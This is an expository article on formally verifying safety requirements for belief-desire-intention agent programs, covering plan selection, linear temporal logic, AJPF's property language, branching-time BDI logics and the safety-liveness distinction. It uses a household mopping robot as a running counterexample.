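# Temporal safety properties for belief-desire-intention agents

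## How a belief-desire-intention program chooses what to do

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses and carries out plans by consulting explicit beliefs, goals (the "desires" of the name) and intentions. Engineers use BDI agents where software has to operate in a changing environment without a person directing each step. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) lists a Mars rover, Earth-orbiting satellites and robotic arms that process nuclear waste as example applications.

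In a belief-desire-intention program, the psychological words are names for data structures. A belief, for example, is an entry such as `person(hall)` in a database called the belief base. A programmer typically writes the plans before the program starts, and the running agent only chooses among them. Each choice depends on the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has already adopted, all of which an outsider can read. One can therefore ask, before the agent runs, whether it could ever choose to do something dangerous to a person, with some hope of an answer that covers every way the program might behave.

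### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) made the classic argument for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions separate. Their example was OASIS, an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. The program had to estimate when each arriving aircraft would land, put the arrivals in order and issue instructions to achieve that order. Only some aircraft reported the wind, at some places and times, so no single sensor reading covered the whole situation. The program therefore needed to store a picture of the world and update it piece by piece. The stored entries were its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff distinguished belief from knowledge because an entry can be false if a sensor is less accurate, or conditions change faster, than the designer assumed. The program's desires were its objectives, such as landing flight QF001 at 19:00, landing QF003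 at 19:01 and getting as many aircraft as possible through the runway, which may not all be achievable together.

Rao and Georgeff had the program store its current course of action, called its intentions, alongside its beliefs and desires, and reconsider that choice only under certain conditions. A program that recomputed its best action after every change might still be computing while the aircraft fly on, but one that never reconsidered might carry out a schedule that the weather had already ruined. The OASIS component that orders arrivals keeps its schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can land on time. If the wind shifts but every aircraft can still land on time, the component keeps the schedule, whereas classical decision theory would require recalculating the whole sequence.

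An intention is a goal for which the agent has already selected a plan. Committing to a plan saves computation, but it can reduce safety because a choice that was harmless when the agent made it can stay in force after circumstances have changed.

Rao and Georgeff chose to represent beliefs and intentions with explicit data structures, partly because they expected this to simplify verification. They noted that a program can be specified in terms of beliefs and intentions without having matching data structures. They also restricted beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if", because a program that had to prove theorems before each action might take unboundedly long to act.

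The idea that intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs came from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejected some philosophers' attempts to reduce intentions to a mix of the two, arguing that people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into later reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied the idea to artificial agents with limited resources, whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning they have to do. In software, Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System appeared in 1987, and in 1996 Anand Rao distilled its essentials into AgentSpeak, a small logic-based language. Jason is a well-known Java-based interpreter for AgentSpeak. Gwendolen, which Dennis and Farwer presented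 in 2008, belongs to the same family. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) can check Gwendolen programs directly, searching the possible behaviours of a BDI program for violations of a requirement.

### The form of a plan

The languages differ in detail but share one model of a plan, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) traces from the early systems to recent ones. A plan is a rule with a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that prompts the agent to consider the plan, such as a new goal or belief. The guard (many papers call it the context) is a condition, usually on the agent's beliefs, that must hold before the agent can use the plan. The body is a sequence of steps, which can be actions in the world, changes to the belief base, or further goals.

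Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, writes a plan as trigger : {guard} ← body. In that notation, a household robot with three plans could look like this:

```
1.  +!clean(hall) : {¬B person(hall)} ← fetch(mop); mop(hall); return(mop)
2.  +!clean(hall) : {true}            ← fetch(vacuum); vacuum(hall); return(vacuum)
3.  +person(hall) : {B wet(hall)}     ← say(careful)
```

An exclamation mark denotes a goal and a plus sign means that something has been added, so `+!clean(hall)` is the event of acquiring the goal of cleaning the hall. The event `+person(hall)` has no exclamation mark, so it means the agent has come to believe that someone is in the hall. In a guard, B stands for a lookup in the belief base. Because people slip on wet floors, the programmer allows mopping only when the hall is empty, allows vacuuming at any time, and includes a warning for anyone who walks in on a wet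 floor.

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines a negative condition as true whenever the belief does not follow from the belief base. Under this rule, the condition `¬B person(hall)` in the guard of plan 1 is true when the robot has looked and found nobody, but also when its camera is broken. In the paper's version of AgentSpeak, each belief is labelled with its source, and a positive condition can require a particular source. In the paper's example, a plan applies only if the agent itself has perceived a drowning person, not if it has only received another agent's report.

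Plan 3 is also unusual in having no goal. Bordini and colleagues criticise plans of this type because their purpose (here, to prevent a fall) exists only in the designer's mind. The resulting intention has a triggering event in place of a goal, so a requirement about the robot's goals would not cover the warning behaviour.

### One reasoning cycle

The interpreter, the part of the language that runs the plans, works in a loop. Suppose the owner has just asked the robot to clean the hall and, before the robot deals with the request, someone steps into view of its camera. One pass through the loop then goes as follows.

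1. A percept arrives. A percept is a piece of information that reaches the agent from its environment, here `person(hall)`. In the algorithm that Bordini and colleagues give, the agent compares its percepts with its belief base, adds what is new, deletes what it no longer perceives, and records an event for every change. The robot now believes `person(hall)`, and two events are waiting, `+!clean(hall)` and `+person(hall)`.
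2. The interpreter chooses an event. Jason deals with only one per cycle, as *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) explains, and AgentSpeak leaves the choice to a function that the programmer defines. Say that it returns `+!clean(hall)`. The other event stays in the queue.
3. The interpreter collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. Plans 1 and 2 qualify.
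4. It evaluates their guards. A relevant plan whose guard holds is applicable. The robot believes that someone is in the hall, so plan 1 drops out.
5. It selects one applicable plan. Only plan 2 is left.
6. It forms an intention: to clean the hall, by means of plan 2. The interpreter stores an intention as a stack. If a step in the body is itself a goal, the plan for that goal goes on top of the stack and the rest waits underneath.
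7. It executes one step. A working agent usually has several intentions in progress, so the interpreter first picks one of them and then takes the next step of the plan on top. The robot goes to fetch the vacuum cleaner.

In a later cycle, the interpreter processes `+person(hall)`. Plan 3 is relevant, but its guard fails because the floor is dry, so the robot stays silent.

Steps 3 to 5 are easy to state exactly. Write P for the set of plans, e for the chosen event, and S for the function that selects among applicable plans:

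Rel(e) = { p ∈ P : the trigger of p matches e }

App(e) = { p ∈ Rel(e) : the agent's beliefs satisfy the guard of p }

selected plan = S(App(e))

The full definitions in Vieira and colleagues also handle variables, so one plan with the trigger `+!clean(Room)` works for every room in the house.

AgentSpeak leaves S to the programmer. By default, Gwendolen takes the applicable plan that the programmer listed first. Had the camera shown an empty hall, plans 1 and 2 would both have been applicable, and the robot would have gone for the mop only because plan 1 is listed first. If the two plans were swapped, it would never mop. Anyone checking a Gwendolen program therefore has to check the order of its plans too.

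When no plan is applicable, basic AgentSpeak discards the event, although practical interpreters normally start a failure-handling procedure. Gwendolen ignores the event if it was only a change of belief. If the event was a goal, Gwendolen records a "problem goal", which another plan can handle, for example by suspending the intention until the agent's beliefs have changed.

Languages also differ in when they update beliefs. According to Dennis, standard Gwendolen creates an intention for a new percept and updates the belief base in a later cycle, while a variant of the language, EASS, updates it immediately. A standard Gwendolen robot can therefore perceive that someone is in the hall before adding that to its belief base, and a guard evaluated in that interval will use the old beliefs.

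The interpreter evaluates a plan's guard in step 4 of the cycle and does not check it again. Once the plan has become part of an intention, its remaining steps go ahead even if the guard no longer holds.

### States and runs

A state is a snapshot of everything the interpreter keeps, including beliefs, waiting events and intentions. Vieira and colleagues also include a label for the current step of the cycle, so that selecting a plan and executing its first action lead to different states. One snapshot at the end of each cycle is enough for an illustration. A run is one possible sequence of the program's states, from its start onwards.

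The same program has many runs, because the environment can deliver different percepts at different moments. Rao and Georgeff modeled the possibilities as a tree in which the system chooses the branch at some nodes and the branch depends on chance at others. A run is one path through the tree.

In the following run, the hall is empty when the owner's request comes up, and someone walks in just afterwards. The run follows the AgentSpeak order of steps, with the belief base updated immediately. Here, *mop* means that the robot has an intention that uses plan 1, *person* means that it believes someone is in the hall, and *wet* means that it believes the hall floor is wet.

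| State | What has just happened | *mop* | *person* | *wet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | The owner has given the goal `clean(hall)` | no | no | no |
| s1 | The robot selected plan 1 and fetched the mop | yes | no | no |
| s2 | Someone came in, and the robot mopped the hall | yes | yes | no |
| s3 | The robot perceived the wet floor and put the mop back, which completed the plan | no | yes | yes |
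| s4 | The person left | no | no | yes |
| s5 | The floor dried, and nothing changes from here on | no | no | no |

The robot has wet the floor where somebody is standing, although the programmer wrote a guard to prevent that. The guard was true when the interpreter evaluated it during the transition to s1, but the person arrived one cycle later.

The warning fails as well. The event `+person(hall)` occurs on the way to s2, when the robot does not yet believe that the floor is wet, so the guard of plan 3 is false and the interpreter discards the event. When the robot later perceives the wet floor, that event is gone, and no plan has `+wet(hall)` as its trigger. Each of the three plans looks sensible on its own. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé (2025) describes writing plans by hand as tedious and highly error-prone,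 and presents a tool that generates AgentSpeak plans from a logical description of the goal. When plans are written by hand, the practical problem is finding runs like this one before they occur in operation.

### Always, eventually, until and release

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about runs. An ordinary statement such as *wet* is true or false in a single state. LTL adds operators for describing the run from a given state onward. Let φ and ψ stand for any statements.

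- □φ, "always φ", holds at a state if φ holds there and at every later state.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", holds at a state if φ holds there or at some later state.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at a state if ψ holds there or at some later state, and φ holds at every state before that one, counting from the present.
- φ R ψ, "φ releases ψ", holds at a state if ψ holds from there up to and including the first state at which φ holds. If φ never holds, ψ must hold forever.

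On the robot's run, ◇*wet* holds at s0 because *wet* is true at s3. The formula □¬(*mop* ∧ *person*), "the robot never intends to mop while it believes that someone is in the hall", fails at s0 because *mop* and *person* are both true at s2, and one such state is enough to violate it. Operators can also be nested. The formula □(*wet* → ◇¬*wet*) means that whenever the robot believes the floor is wet, it will at some point stop believing it. This holds on the run because *wet* is true only at s3 and s4 and is false at s5.

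Until and release are easier to confuse, but only release requires the two conditions to overlap for one state. The formula *mop* U *wet* holds at s1 because *mop* is true at s1 and s2 and *wet* is true at s3. It fails at s0 because neither *mop* nor *wet* is true there. The formula *wet* R *mop* fails at s1 because it would require *mop* to stay true from s1 through s3, the first state at which *wet* is true, and the intention has ended by s3.

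Until and release also differ when the awaited condition never becomes true. From s5 onwards the floor stays dry and the hall stays empty. At s5, ¬*person* U *wet* is false because until requires *wet* to become true at some point, but *wet* R ¬*person* is true because release does not require this. Many prohibitions need release. For example, if a robot must stay out of the nursery until a parent gives permission, "permission R ¬enter" expresses the ban without requiring that a parent ever give it. Because release requires the two conditions to overlap, the robot also cannot enter in the state in which permission arrives.

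The operators ◇, □ and R can all be defined using until (U), since ◇φ is short for true U φ, □φ for ¬◇¬φ, and φ R ψ for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). The separate symbols make formulas easier to read.

A program satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first state of every run. Model checking, an automatic search through the possible runs, is used to check this. The robot's program does not satisfy □¬(*mop* ∧ *person*), and the run in the table is a counterexample. AJPF's formula language has operators for beliefs, intentions and actions. Here, *person*, *wet* and *mop* abbreviate expressions that use the belief and intention operators.

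To rule such runs out, someone might require that "the agent never selects a task that endangers a human", where a task is any goal, plan or action in the program. Before anyone can check this requirement, *never*, *selects* and *endangers* all need exact meanings. *Never* looks like □¬, but the writer still has to decide which runs it covers, and so which behaviour of people and sensors to allow for. *Selects* could refer to the moment when the robot chose plan 1, with the hall empty, or to the moment when it started mopping, with somebody there. This run satisfies the requirement on the first reading and violates it on the second. *Endangers* could refer to what is in the belief base or to what is in the hall, and a robot with a broken camera can satisfy the requirement on the first reading while violating it on the second.

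## Writing beliefs, intentions and actions into temporal formulas

LTL arranges statements in time, but it does not settle whether a single statement such as *person* is true in a given state. For a BDI agent, a tool can settle this by reading the data structures that the interpreter already keeps. AJPF's formula language, the property specification language (PSL), adds five operators to LTL for this purpose. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, gave its grammar:

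```
α ::= B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f) | P(f)
φ ::= α | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ R φ | φ U φ
```

A bar separates alternatives. The first line lists the basic statements α that the five operators form, and the second shows how to build a formula φ from them. Here *ag* stands for the name of an agent, and *f* stands for a single fact without variables, such as `person(hall)`. The symbols ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") are abbreviations, as are □ and ◇.

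The table gives the truth condition of each new operator and an example from the run in which the household robot, r, mops the hall while somebody is standing in it.

| Operator | True in a state if | Example from the run |
|---|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's beliefs, as the agent's programming language defines "follows" | B(r, person(hall)) at s2 and s3 |
| G(ag, f) | f is in the agent's set of goals | G(r, clean(hall)) from s0 to s2 |
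| I(ag, f) | f is in the agent's set of goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it | I(r, clean(hall)) at s1 and s2 |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it | A(r, mop(hall)) at s2 |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment | P(person(hall)) at s2 and s3 |

The belief operator covers more than stored entries, because many agent languages let a programmer add inference rules. A search robot might have a rule for inferring `area_empty` when it believes every square to be empty. B(s, area_empty) can then be true even though the belief base has no such entry. Languages can also differ in which beliefs follow from the same entries and rules, since each interpreter may supply its own test.

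G and I differ only while the agent has a goal but no plan for it yet. G is then true and I is false, and I never becomes true if the agent never finds an applicable plan. AJPF's standard toolkit keeps no separate list of goals and gets them from the stored intentions, some of which contain a goal without a plan.

The intention operator takes a goal as its argument, so it does not show which plan the agent selected. I(r, clean(hall)) is true whether the robot has chosen to mop or to vacuum, so it cannot stand for the statement *mop* in the earlier prohibition on mopping with somebody in the hall. One remedy is to make mopping a separate goal, such as `mopped(hall)`, which the robot adopts in plan 1 and carries out through another plan. The prohibition then becomes □¬(I(r, mopped(hall)) ∧ B(r, person(hall))). The way the programmer divides the work into goals therefore partly determines what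 a formula can distinguish.

The action operator refers to the agent's most recent action. A(r, return(mop)) becomes true at s3 and stays true at s4 and s5, when the robot is idle, because no later action has replaced it. This can cause false alarms in formulas about selecting a task.

AJPF generally evaluates PSL formulas at the end of each reasoning cycle, so it misses a goal that the agent adopts and drops within one cycle. The published definition of φ R ψ reverses the usual order of the arguments, so φ is the condition that has to persist. The formulas below keep the usual order, but anyone who enters a release formula into AJPF should first test which order it uses.

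### Reading formulas aloud

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied PSL to two rescue robots in work they first posted in 2013. A searcher, s, looks for a person buried under rubble on a small grid, and a lifter, l, clears the rubble away. One formula about the searcher is

□(B(s, can_leave) → (B(s, found) ∨ B(s, area_empty)))

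The formula means that whenever the searcher believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. AJPF proved this for every possible sequence of sensor reports, each indicating either a human or no human.

Another formula combines belief and intention. Leaving out the robot's name, it is

B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. The formula includes the intention because the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, which may never happen. Dennis and colleagues therefore could not prove that the lifter eventually believes the human is free, but they proved the formula with the intention included, since forming an intention depends on the program alone.

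As printed, the formula has no □ in front, so it applies only to the first state of a run. A robot that starts work without having found anyone satisfies it trivially. Putting □ in front of the whole formula extends it to humans the robot finds later.

The position of □ matters in another of the rescue formulas, which is about searching the entire grid:

□¬B(s, human) → (◇B(s, at(0,0)) ∧ ◇B(s, at(0,1)) ∧ … ∧ ◇B(s, at(2,2)))

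The □ covers only the part before the arrow, so the formula means that if the searcher never believes it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some point believe it is in that square. If □ covered the whole implication, the searcher would have to visit every square again after each moment at which it didn't believe it saw a human. The formula lists the squares one by one because PSL has no "for all". Papers often write ∀ as shorthand for such a list, which works only if the list is finite.

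A formula can also mention several agents. The assumption that messages get through is

□(B(s, sent(lifter, human(x,y))) → ◇B(l, rec(searcher, human(x,y))))

Whenever the searcher believes it has sent the lifter a human's position, the lifter eventually believes it has received that position. In an actual check, numbers replace x and y. Neither of these beliefs is about the other agent's beliefs.

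### Why the operators are shallow

Dennis and colleagues describe PSL's belief, goal and intention operators as shallow. PSL's belief operator applies only to a single fact, so it is little more than a label for the result of a lookup. In a full logic of belief, the operator can apply to any formula, including one that contains "or", "eventually" or another belief operator.

In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain how AJPF uses these labels. At the start of a check, AJPF lists the lookups the formula needs, such as whether agent 1 believes it has reached its destination. After each step of the program, it performs these lookups and labels the new state with the true or false results. The rest is ordinary LTL checking on a graph of labelled states, which needs no theory of belief.

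The restriction also rules out negation inside a belief. PSL allows ¬B(r, person(hall)), "the robot does not believe that someone is in the hall", but not B(r, ¬person(hall)), "the robot believes that nobody is in the hall". A robot with a broken camera satisfies only the first. Dennis and colleagues conflate the two when they introduce their method. They write the requirement as □B ¬bad but explain it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is □¬B bad. To require in PSL that the robot believes the hall is empty, the programmer needs a separate fact such as `empty(hall)`, which the camera software reports only after a clear view. The formula □(I(r, mopped(hall)) → B(r, empty(hall))) then forbids the robot to intend to mop the hall when its camera is broken, provided that it does not keep an old belief that the hall is empty.

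PSL also cannot express beliefs about the future. It can express ◇B(r, wet(hall)), "the robot will at some point believe that the floor is wet", but not B(r, ◇wet(hall)), "the robot believes that the floor will at some point be wet". This is a serious limitation for the requirement that an agent never select a task it believes *would* endanger a human, because "would" refers to what happens after the selection. The usual workaround is to name the prediction, for example `endangers(mop(hall))`, and have the program add that fact to its beliefs when appropriate. The model checker treats the name as an arbitrary label with no connection to any later state in which somebody slips. If the program's rules for adding the fact are wrong, the requirement's formula can hold on every run even though the robot keeps causing accidents.

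An agent also cannot have beliefs about another agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot should warn only visitors who do not know that the floor is wet. The condition "the robot believes that the visitor does not believe the floor is wet" puts one belief operator inside another, so the programmer again has to invent a fact, such as `unaware(visitor)`, and decide when the robot should believe it.

PSL also lacks LTL's "next" operator, which refers to the state immediately after the present one. Dennis and colleagues left it out partly because it complicates the checking algorithm, and partly because it is unclear whether the next step of a BDI program is a single interpreter rule being applied or a whole reasoning cycle. As a result, "if someone walks in, the robot stops at the next step" has no direct translation. PSL can express "if someone walks in, the robot eventually stops", but this permits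 any delay.

### Belief and intention over branching futures

The logics that Rao and Georgeff developed in the 1990s have none of these restrictions on what an agent can believe. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), a possible world is a tree with a single past and many futures, whose branches represent the agent's choices. The formula optional(ψ) is true at a point in the tree if ψ holds on at least one path from that point, and inevitable(ψ) is true if ψ holds on every such path.

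An agent usually cannot tell which of several worlds it is in. For each world w and time t, the logic therefore specifies a set 𝓑(w, t) of worlds that the agent considers possible. It believes whatever is true in all of them:

BEL(φ) is true in w at time t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in 𝓑(w, t).

The operators GOAL and INTEND work the same way, each with its own set of worlds. The operators nest freely because φ can itself contain BEL, INTEND, optional or ◇. The logic also handles the case of the broken camera, where some of the worlds the robot considers possible have a person in the hall and others do not, so BEL(person) and BEL(¬person) are both false.

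A standard example in this literature is a patient who goes to the dentist for a filling, knowing that it will hurt. In Rao and Georgeff's notation, her state of mind is

INTEND(inevitable ◇filled) ∧ BEL(inevitable □(filled → pain)) ∧ ¬INTEND(inevitable ◇pain)

She intends to have the tooth filled, and she believes that in every possible future a filling comes with pain, but she does not intend the pain. PSL cannot express her belief, which is about every moment of every future. The whole formula is consistent in Rao and Georgeff's logic because the worlds that represent her intentions can include some she does not believe possible, and in one of those the filling is painless.

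The example also shows that a ban on intending harm would let a robot knowingly endanger somebody, as long as it did not intend the harm. The formula describes such a robot if the filling is replaced with a mopped floor and the pain with a visitor's fall. The same problem arises in PSL, where I(r, injured(visitor)) is true only if injuring the visitor is one of the robot's goals. A useful requirement has to connect the task the agent intends with the danger it believes the task involves. Rao and Georgeff's logic can express this connection directly, but in PSL the specifier has to invent a fact such as `endangers(mop(hall))`.

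Some of their principles about intentions can be translated into PSL. A blindly committed agent, in their terms, keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, which for a single goal f is □(I(r, f) → (B(r, f) R (I(r, f) ∨ B(r, f)))). A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. The air traffic program OASIS was single-minded, because it dropped its schedule once it no longer believed that the next aircraft could land on time. The condition for giving up is ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), which puts a statement about possible futures inside a belief, and PSL has no equivalent.

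### Why checkable languages gave this up

A running program has one belief base and no set of possible worlds for a model checker to inspect. Agents in Rao and Georgeff's logic also believe every logical truth and every logical consequence of their beliefs. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged this as a known problem of such logics, called logical omniscience. An actual agent draws only the conclusions that its rules produce, so a checker that used BEL would report beliefs that the program does not have.

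Rao and Georgeff (1998) noted in *Decision procedures for BDI logics* that most formal theories of BDI agents lacked complete sets of axioms, which left it unclear how the theories could help anyone build an agent. They supplied axioms and decision procedures for a family of branching-time BDI logics. Such a procedure can determine whether a specification is consistent, meaning that some conceivable agent could satisfy it, but not whether a particular program does.

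Rao and Georgeff also built assumptions about rational behaviour into the logic as axioms. Under one of these, an agent that intends a basic action performs it immediately. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone the action. BDI interpreters routinely postpone steps because they advance one intention at a time. PSL has no such axioms, not even one requiring beliefs to be consistent, so an agent might believe both `door(open)` and `door(closed)`. Anyone who wants to exclude this has to write the consistency requirement as a formula and check it.

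This tradeoff is reasonable for software because PSL gives definite answers about real code, even though the programmer has to supply any beliefs the agent should have about the future or other minds as named facts.

 the programmer has to supply, as named facts, whatever the agent should believe about the future or about other minds.

### An earlier logic for AgentSpeak

*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) makes the same choice in its logic for AgentSpeak programs. The logic combines LTL without "next" with the operators Bel, Des and Int, which take only single facts. It defines each operator by the contents of the interpreter's data structures. An agent believes what is in its belief base. It intends the goals that triggered the plans in its current intentions, including suspended ones. It desires everything it intends, plus any goals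 still waiting for a plan.

The logic's action operator, (Does r a), is true if agent r has requested action a and a is the next action that the environment will execute. A formula can therefore state what must be true just before an action. In an example with two cleaning robots, one formula requires that whenever robot r1 is about to move on to the next square, it believes that it is still checking squares and is not at the incinerator. PSL's action operator, A, becomes true only after the action has changed the environment, when the conditions under which the agent acted may have changed too.

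Robot r1 collects garbage and takes it to r2, which burns it. Bordini and colleagues wrote six formulas for this program and expected all of them to hold, but the first one failed:

□((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) → ◇garbage(r2))

The formula means that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its own position, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. The model checkers found a run in which r1 delivers the last piece and r2 burns it before r1 has updated its beliefs. Briefly, r1 still believes there is garbage at its position, although there will never be any again. The robots had done their job, but the formula was wrong because it did not allow for the delay between a change in the world and the matching change in belief.

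### Formulas about what could happen

An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, so it cannot express that an agent is still able to reach a given state. For example, suppose the household robot must always be able to get back to its charging dock. The LTL formula □◇docked is too strong, because it requires the robot to keep returning there on every run. The requirement is only that from every state the robot reaches, at least one possible continuation leads to the dock, even if the robot never takes it. Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses this as AG EF docked, where A means "on all paths", E means "on some path", and G and F are CTL's symbols for □ and ◇.

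In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) applied CTL to the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak. Their example is a drone that retrieves objects and may suffer an engine or sensor fault. The basic statements in their formulas are patterns that match part of the program's state, such as an intention with no steps left. Most of their properties concern all paths. For example, if the drone believes it has parked after an engine fault, it eventually adopts the task of sending its location to a human colleague. One property is instead that there always exists a path on which the drone's estimate of its own progress matches the true figure. All the properties held in a model with 44 states.

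Standard CAN removes an intention when it can make no further progress, whether it succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues also added a status to each task (pending, active, success or failure), so that a formula can tell the two outcomes apart. PSL's intention operator has the same weakness as standard CAN, since I(r, clean(hall)) becomes false both when the robot finishes and when it gives up. A PSL formula has to use a belief about the result to distinguish the two cases.

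EF docked does not specify whose choices lead to the dock, so it is true even if the robot can get there only when a visitor steps aside. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) separates the agents' choices. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A can act so as to guarantee φ, whatever everyone else does. ATL normally lets them use any physically possible action, whereas a BDI agent can only follow its plans. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, therefore defined a variant, BDI-ATLES, with formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ. Here ω assigns sets of plans to some of the agents, and ϱ assigns goals to the same agents, which then act only as those plans and goals allow.

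One example is a game in which two players compete for a piece of gold, and the first to bring it to the depot wins. A player with plans for moving, picking up and dropping can guarantee a win from the starting position. Without the plans for picking up gold, the same player may lose, even in the same physical situation. Comparing the formula with and without ω and ϱ therefore shows whether a failure is due to the world or to a missing plan.

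The choice of group A affects how strict a safety formula is. ⟨⟨r⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} □¬injured means that the robot *can* use its plans in a way that avoids injuries, not that it will. Yadav and Sardina prove that giving the members of A more plans never makes such a formula false. The formula would remain true even if the robot gained a plan that injures people, because the robot could still choose its other plans. The formula with an empty group, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} □¬injured, is stricter. It means that nobody is injured whichever of its applicable plans the robot uses, and whatever the agents without assigned plans do.

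Checking time in BDI-ATLES can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals, but it is polynomial when the goals are conditions that the agents restore whenever they are violated, such as a minimum fuel level. The logic covers only single-action plans and assumes that every agent can observe the true state of the environment. This assumption is the more serious limitation for questions of danger, because the logic cannot represent a robot mopping a hall that it wrongly believes to be empty.

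## Which requirements are safety properties and which are not

When somebody walks in on the mopping robot at s2, an observer can tell at once that the robot has broken the rule □¬(*mop* ∧ *person*), and nothing the robot does later will change that. If the rule were instead that the robot must eventually put out a warning sign, an observer could never declare it broken, because the sign might still go up in the next state. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a rule that something will not happen a safety property and a rule that something must happen a liveness property. His examples were "the program never stops with a wrong answer" for safety and "the program stops" for liveness.

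Engineers call any requirement about harm a "safety requirement", but such a requirement is not always a safety property. For example, "eventually pull the child out of the water" is about preventing harm, but it is a liveness property. "Never print page 7 before page 6" is a safety property, even though breaking it would harm nobody.

### Bad prefixes

Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. He dates the exact definition of safety to his own work of 1984, and credits the definition of liveness to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, which repeats its last state forever if the program stops. A property P is a set of such sequences, namely those that satisfy the requirement. Write σ for an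 infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, and αβ for a finite sequence α followed by an infinite sequence β. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

The finite piece σᵢ in the definition of safety is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of it can satisfy the property. For □¬(*mop* ∧ *person*), the states s0, s1 and s2 form a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. The formula □(*wet* → ◇¬*wet*), for example, is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states could continue with a dry floor.

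In both definitions, β can be any sequence of states, including one that the program could never produce, so the classification depends only on the requirement. For example, "the robot eventually stops" is a liveness property even if the robot has no way to stop.

Requirements usually come in lists. The conjunction of safety properties is also a safety property, but the conjunction of liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the robot stays in the hall" and "from some point on, the robot stays out of the hall" are both liveness properties, since each can still come true after any beginning. Their conjunction is not a liveness property, because no run satisfies both.

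### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is the rule that the robot must stay out of the nursery until a parent gives permission, written ¬enter U permission. A run can violate this formula in two ways. The robot may enter without permission, which shows in a finite part of the run, or permission may never arrive, which does not. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of recurring requirements for mobile robots, includes another example, in which a robot must enter a location exactly three times. This requirement combines a safety property, "at most three times", with a liveness property, "at least three times".

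Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense sets, but the definitions of safety and liveness are enough to understand the idea.

1. Start with any property P. Let S be the set of runs that have no bad prefix for P, meaning that every finite beginning can still continue into some run in P. S contains P, and it is a safety property because a run falls outside S only if it has a bad prefix.
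2. Let L be the set of runs that are either in P or outside S. A run that is in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α can continue into a run in P, that run is also in L. If it cannot, α is a bad prefix, so every continuation of α is outside S and therefore in L.

In the nursery example, S is "no entry before permission". The runs in S but not in P are those in which the robot waits forever for permission, and L excludes exactly those runs.

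The distinction is useful because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. To prove a liveness property, one argues that the program keeps getting closer to the required event, assuming that it keeps running all its parts. Lamport's safety proofs allow executions in which only one of several processes ever takes a step, but he had to rule those executions out to prove liveness. A BDI interpreter with several intentions raises the same difficulty. If it always advances the mopping intention and never the intention to stop, the robot never stops, even if its plan for stopping is correct.

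### Five forms of requirement about danger

Most requirements about danger to people follow one of a few templates. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) translates instructions for robots using a small library of templates, including "avoid", "avoid until" and "reaction". The table applies such templates to the household robot. M stands for I(r, mopped(hall)), the intention to mop the hall, and ○ is LTL's "next" operator.

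| Requirement | Formula | A run that violates it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intend to mop with someone in the hall | □¬(M ∧ B(r, person(hall))) | The robot decides to mop an empty hall, and someone walks in | Safety |
| Do not mop until a check has found the hall empty | B(r, empty(hall)) R ¬M | The robot decides to mop before its camera has reported anything | Safety |
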